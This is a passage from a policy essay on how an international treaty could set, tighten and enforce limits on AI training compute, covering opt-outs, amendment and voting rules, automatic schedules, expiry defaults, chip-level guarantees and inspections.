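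A cap on training works differently if its purpose is to prevent a dangerous model from existing anywhere. If four states could train such a model and three accept the lower limit, the danger depends mainly on the fourth. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that an opt-out by a leading state would undo most of what the others had gained.

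Accepting a threshold late wouldn't undo the damage either. Governments that opted out of early Stockholm listings later withdrew their notices, and the delay caused some extra pollution. But an AI model trained during such a delay could remain in use indefinitely. Barnett points out that a state could delete the model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies survived. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

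One opt-out may also encourage others. A government that accepts the lower limit while a rival refuses it puts itself at a disadvantage in an industry it probably considers vital, so each government has a reason to wait for its rivals to decide. Six parties opted out of the Stockholm listing of UV-328, though much less was at stake.

A good argument for keeping an opt-out anyway is that a state that loses a vote and can't opt out may leave the agreement altogether, and then neither the 10^24 limit nor the inspections would apply to it. Drafters could attach a condition to the opt-out. A state that rejected the 10^23 ban could continue training between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, but only with foreign inspectors on site who could refuse a run. The other parties would keep some control over the runs that worried them, and the state would still have a reason to stay. The state might refuse the inspectors,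 but the other parties would then at least know that it would not accept oversight of those runs.

The same reasoning applies to how a treaty enters into force. Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring the cap into force without restraining anyone. A better clause would name the states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

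### Would states join on these terms?

A government might refuse to join an agreement if other governments could later change its obligations. Research on treaty flexibility only partly supports this worry.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled states that want to cooperate but learn how the gains will be divided only as the agreement operates. The more uncertain they are about the division, the more they want a chance to renegotiate. Koremenos tested the idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its original 25-year term. AI involves at least as much of this uncertainty, since nobody knows which countries a compute cap would hurt most in five years.

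But renegotiation, unlike a majority vote, lets each state refuse new terms. Koremenos's model therefore supports expiry dates and scheduled reviews more than it supports letting a majority lower the limit.

A more recent model suggests a drawback to frequent decisions. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) considers two parties to an agreement that favours one of them, though neither knows which. They find out as disputes arise, and either can leave at any time. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vague terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. If that holds for AI, yearly votes on a precise number could shorten an agreement's life, because a government that kept losing them would soon conclude that the agreement worked against it. The model is abstract, however, and inspectors could not check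 compliance with a vague FLOP limit.

Membership figures don't show that binding votes keep states away. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention can bind governments that lose a vote, yet they have more parties (198 and 193) than the Rotterdam Convention (167), where any party can veto a listing. This comparison proves little because the treaties differ in many other ways. The Montreal Protocol, for example, also paid developing countries' costs.

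The Stockholm Convention offers better evidence, because each state could choose its own rule when it joined. Most accepted the default, under which amendments bind a state unless it objects, but 18 states, including China, India and Russia, kept an opt-in rule. An AI agreement would depend far more on a few leading producers, whose governments are the most likely to insist on consenting to each change.

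Finke assumes that governments care less about sovereignty when they believe more strongly in a large-scale risk, citing as an example the inspections that states accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If he is right, governments negotiating after a serious AI accident might accept a voting rule they would reject today.

### Making limits easier to tighten than to relax

*Treaty amendment procedures*, by Bélanger and Morin, surveyed 491 amendment procedures across 691 environmental agreements and found that having one doesn't necessarily help an agreement adapt. The details of the procedure matter, and for a compute limit, so does whether the limit is being raised or lowered.

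Because a fixed compute limit weakens over time, a deadlock favours governments that want it looser. Drafters could correct this by letting two thirds of the parties lower the limit but requiring consensus to raise it.

Governments would have good reason to fear such a rule. A cautious majority could lower the limit enough to stop harmless research, and a single government could then block any increase. Governments that foresaw this would bargain for a higher limit at the start, which might cancel the rule's benefit.

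*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the opposite arrangement, in which rules can only become more permissive, so nobody would have to worry about what later rules might demand. Aarne and Petrie think this would often be a mistake, because new evidence may justify new restrictions. The arrangement might work if governments set a very strict limit after a major incident and then allowed particular kinds of training as they proved safe.

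The fear of a one-way rule is reasonable, but drafters could reduce it by limiting the easy vote to changes that restore the original level of protection. In the example, lowering the ban to 10^23 would keep the original bargain, because it would cover the capability that the parties agreed to ban at 10^24. Any cut deeper than the technical body's finding would need the harder vote. If later tests showed that the finding was wrong, the parties should be able to reverse the cut by the same two-thirds vote.

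### A number that moves by formula

The agreement could instead set a schedule in advance, such as dividing the limit by three every year. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out dates work similarly, since each step takes effect without a new vote.

Nobody knows by what factor the threshold should fall. If it fell too fast, it would ban harmless models, and if it fell too slowly, it would seem current when it wasn't. Linking the factor to benchmark results wouldn't solve this, because developers could manipulate the tests.

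But a fixed limit is also a guess, and usually a worse one. If the true rate is 6× a year and the schedule assumes 3×, the limit will be twice as high as it should be after one year and four times as high after two, compared with 36 times as high for a fixed limit. If the true rate is 2.2×, the lowest published estimate, the schedule will make the limit slightly less than twice as strict as intended after two years. The parties could vote each year to correct the schedule, and if they failed to agree, the limit would still move in roughly the right direction.

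The schedule needs a floor. Starting from 10^24, a limit that fell 3-fold a year would reach 10^22 in just over four years. Scher and colleagues considered models of that size innocuous in 2025, and inspectors would have great trouble finding the chips that could train them. The parties should have to decide explicitly whether to go lower.

### A strict default with an expiry date

Drafters could give the limit an expiry date and a stricter replacement, so that a deadlock would not leave the old limit in place. For instance, the 10^23 limit might last two years and then fall to 10^22 unless the parties renewed or replaced it. A government that wanted to keep training larger models would have to negotiate, whereas under Finke's proposal it could wait.

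Aarne and Petrie propose enforcing this with a security processor built into each AI chip. The processor would allow only the kinds of computing that an agreed set of rules permits. The major governments would all have to sign each new set digitally, and each set would expire after perhaps three months. If no new rules had arrived by then, the chip would either lock or fall back to a restrictive basic set.

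An expiry date also gives every signatory leverage over the others. A government could refuse to renew until it won an unrelated concession. If it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could also disable everyone else's chips by withholding its signature.

Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules when the parties can't agree on new ones. The basic set of rules also helps, because governments can tolerate a deadlock more easily if ordinary uses of AI continue. A small group of lenient governments might still secretly extend the old rules for their own chips after signing stricter ones. A serial number on each signature could prevent this by ensuring that two sets of rules are never valid at once.

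Letting a majority extend the old limit does not work in a council of two. If either the United States or China could extend it alone, either could prevent the strict default from ever taking effect. If both had to agree, either could force the limit down to 10^22 by refusing. With three governments, any two could put pressure on the third. An expiry date therefore needs a larger council, or a fallback mild enough that no government gains much by threatening to use it.

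### A general-purpose clause behind the number

Of these procedures, only the emergency order covers the period between the finding and the new limit. A general-purpose criterion could also cover it by banning the training of any model with a named dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, however little compute the training used. Once the technical body had published its finding, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train such a model could no longer claim that the run was lawful because it fell below the limit.

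The draft by Scher and colleagues already includes something similar. Article I forbids developing artificial superintelligence "by any means", and Article II adds a presumption that any unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. The numerical limits therefore make the general ban easier to apply, because an inspector who finds an illegal run does not have to prove what it was for.

The clause is much weaker for training runs below the threshold. Nobody can test a model before training it, so a developer could honestly say it had not expected the result. An inspector would have to judge intentions, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose general ban did not stop the Novichok poisonings.

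A vague ban could also be dangerous. The draft allows "Protective Actions", up to sabotage and military strikes, against a state credibly suspected of developing superintelligence illegally, so a government could use an unclear clause to justify attacking a rival's data centre.

The clause would still be worth having if its duties depended on what a developer knows instead of what it intends. A developer that discovered the named capability in a model of any size would have to stop training, secure the weights and tell the technical body. Only exceeding the numerical threshold, or refusing an order to stop, would justify penalties. Honest developers would stop and report early, but the clause would do little about dishonest ones, who would be harder to catch under any rule.

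### Experts whose proposals stand unless rejected

The parties could also let the technical body set the limit itself, while keeping the right to reject its decision within a fixed period. As with the EU's threshold, busy or undecided governments would no longer hold up a change.

Critics could fairly object that the experts would be making political decisions and presenting them as technical ones. Experts cannot determine from a benchmark how much risk to accept, or how much useful research to give up to reduce it. Governments would try to appoint experts who shared their views, and a body that everyone saw as partisan would lose its authority.

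A suitable procedure would give the experts a narrow question. The treaty would name the capability, and the experts would report how much compute is now needed to reach it. They could lower the compute limit to that figure but no further, and by no more than a factor of ten in a year. They would publish their tests, except for details that would help someone build a weapon. The parties would still decide which capabilities to ban and when to lift a ban.

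The rule for rejecting a proposal then matters a great deal. If one government can reject it, the procedure is as easy to block as Rotterdam's. If rejection needs a simple majority of all the parties, a mistaken proposal might survive because too few governments voted. A majority of those voting, at a special session within 90 days, seems a better compromise. The emergency order should last until that session, because a 30-day order would leave a gap before it, and any delay in calling the session could lengthen that gap.

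### Two vetoes or many votes

Scher and colleagues' draft lets the United States and China each veto a change, but if both governments want a lower limit, they can adopt it the same day.

Each extra veto makes a limit harder to tighten. Aarne and Petrie note that when every member of a group must approve a restriction, the most risk-tolerant member sets the level, and a larger group will usually contain a more tolerant member. This is a reason against adding vetoes to the council, and also a reason to doubt the first two.

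Voting has a different weakness. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write rules to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or to make a leading state share its technology. They therefore expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block changes by themselves, which would be 34 out of 100 if a rule needed 67 to pass. A double majority on the Montreal model would also let a single state block changes if one of the groups were very small. In a group of only the United States and China, "more than half" would mean both, so either could block a change.

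Some agreements share power without giving every strong state a veto. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, which would give them a stake in the rules.

An AI agreement could combine these ideas by setting different voting rules for raising and lowering the limit. Raising it would require the approval of both the United States and China, plus a majority of a wider council. Lowering it to match a technical finding would require a council majority that included at least one of the two. Neither country alone could then stop the council from lowering a limit that was getting weaker, and the other members could not lower it if both objected.

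The government that lost such a vote might still leave. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily accept a lower limit that it had opposed and the other had supported, so both might insist on a full veto. The automatic schedule would then become the most important part of the agreement, because a veto would leave a falling limit in place instead of a fixed one. A government that wanted to stop the limit falling would need the other's consent.

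### Inspections that can follow a lower limit

The comparison rested on the optimistic assumption that governments could enforce the 10^23 limit as soon as it took effect. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Those chips would need two years to reach the old limit, but only about ten weeks to reach the new one.

Restoring the two-year margin would require cutting the allowance tenfold, to one or two chips. Sixteen H100s, the present allowance, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit affects few individuals. An allowance of one or two would extend the restrictions to equipment costing some $30,000 to $60,000, which many university laboratories and small companies own.

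Governments would also struggle to find small clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They mention 8 chips as a possible lower allowance, but 8 chips could still reach 10^23 FLOP in about five months.

Several small clusters could also share one training run over the internet. The draft tries to make this harder by limiting the memory and connection speed of unmonitored clusters. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic such a run would produce, although a skilled operator might disguise it.

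The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose would ease this problem, because a new set of rules would change the limit and its enforcement together. But no such system is ready, and Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Governments would still have to deal with the chips already in use.

Until then, each proposal to lower the limit should include an inspection plan that states how many chips owners may keep, how long they have to hand over the rest, and which sites inspectors will visit first. Scher and colleagues suggest that, at the start of their agreement, the largest data centres be declared within 10 days and smaller ones over the following weeks. The same order would suit a later reduction. A ban at 10^23 could apply to large, monitored sites on the first day, while inspectors spent the next few months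 looking for the small ones.
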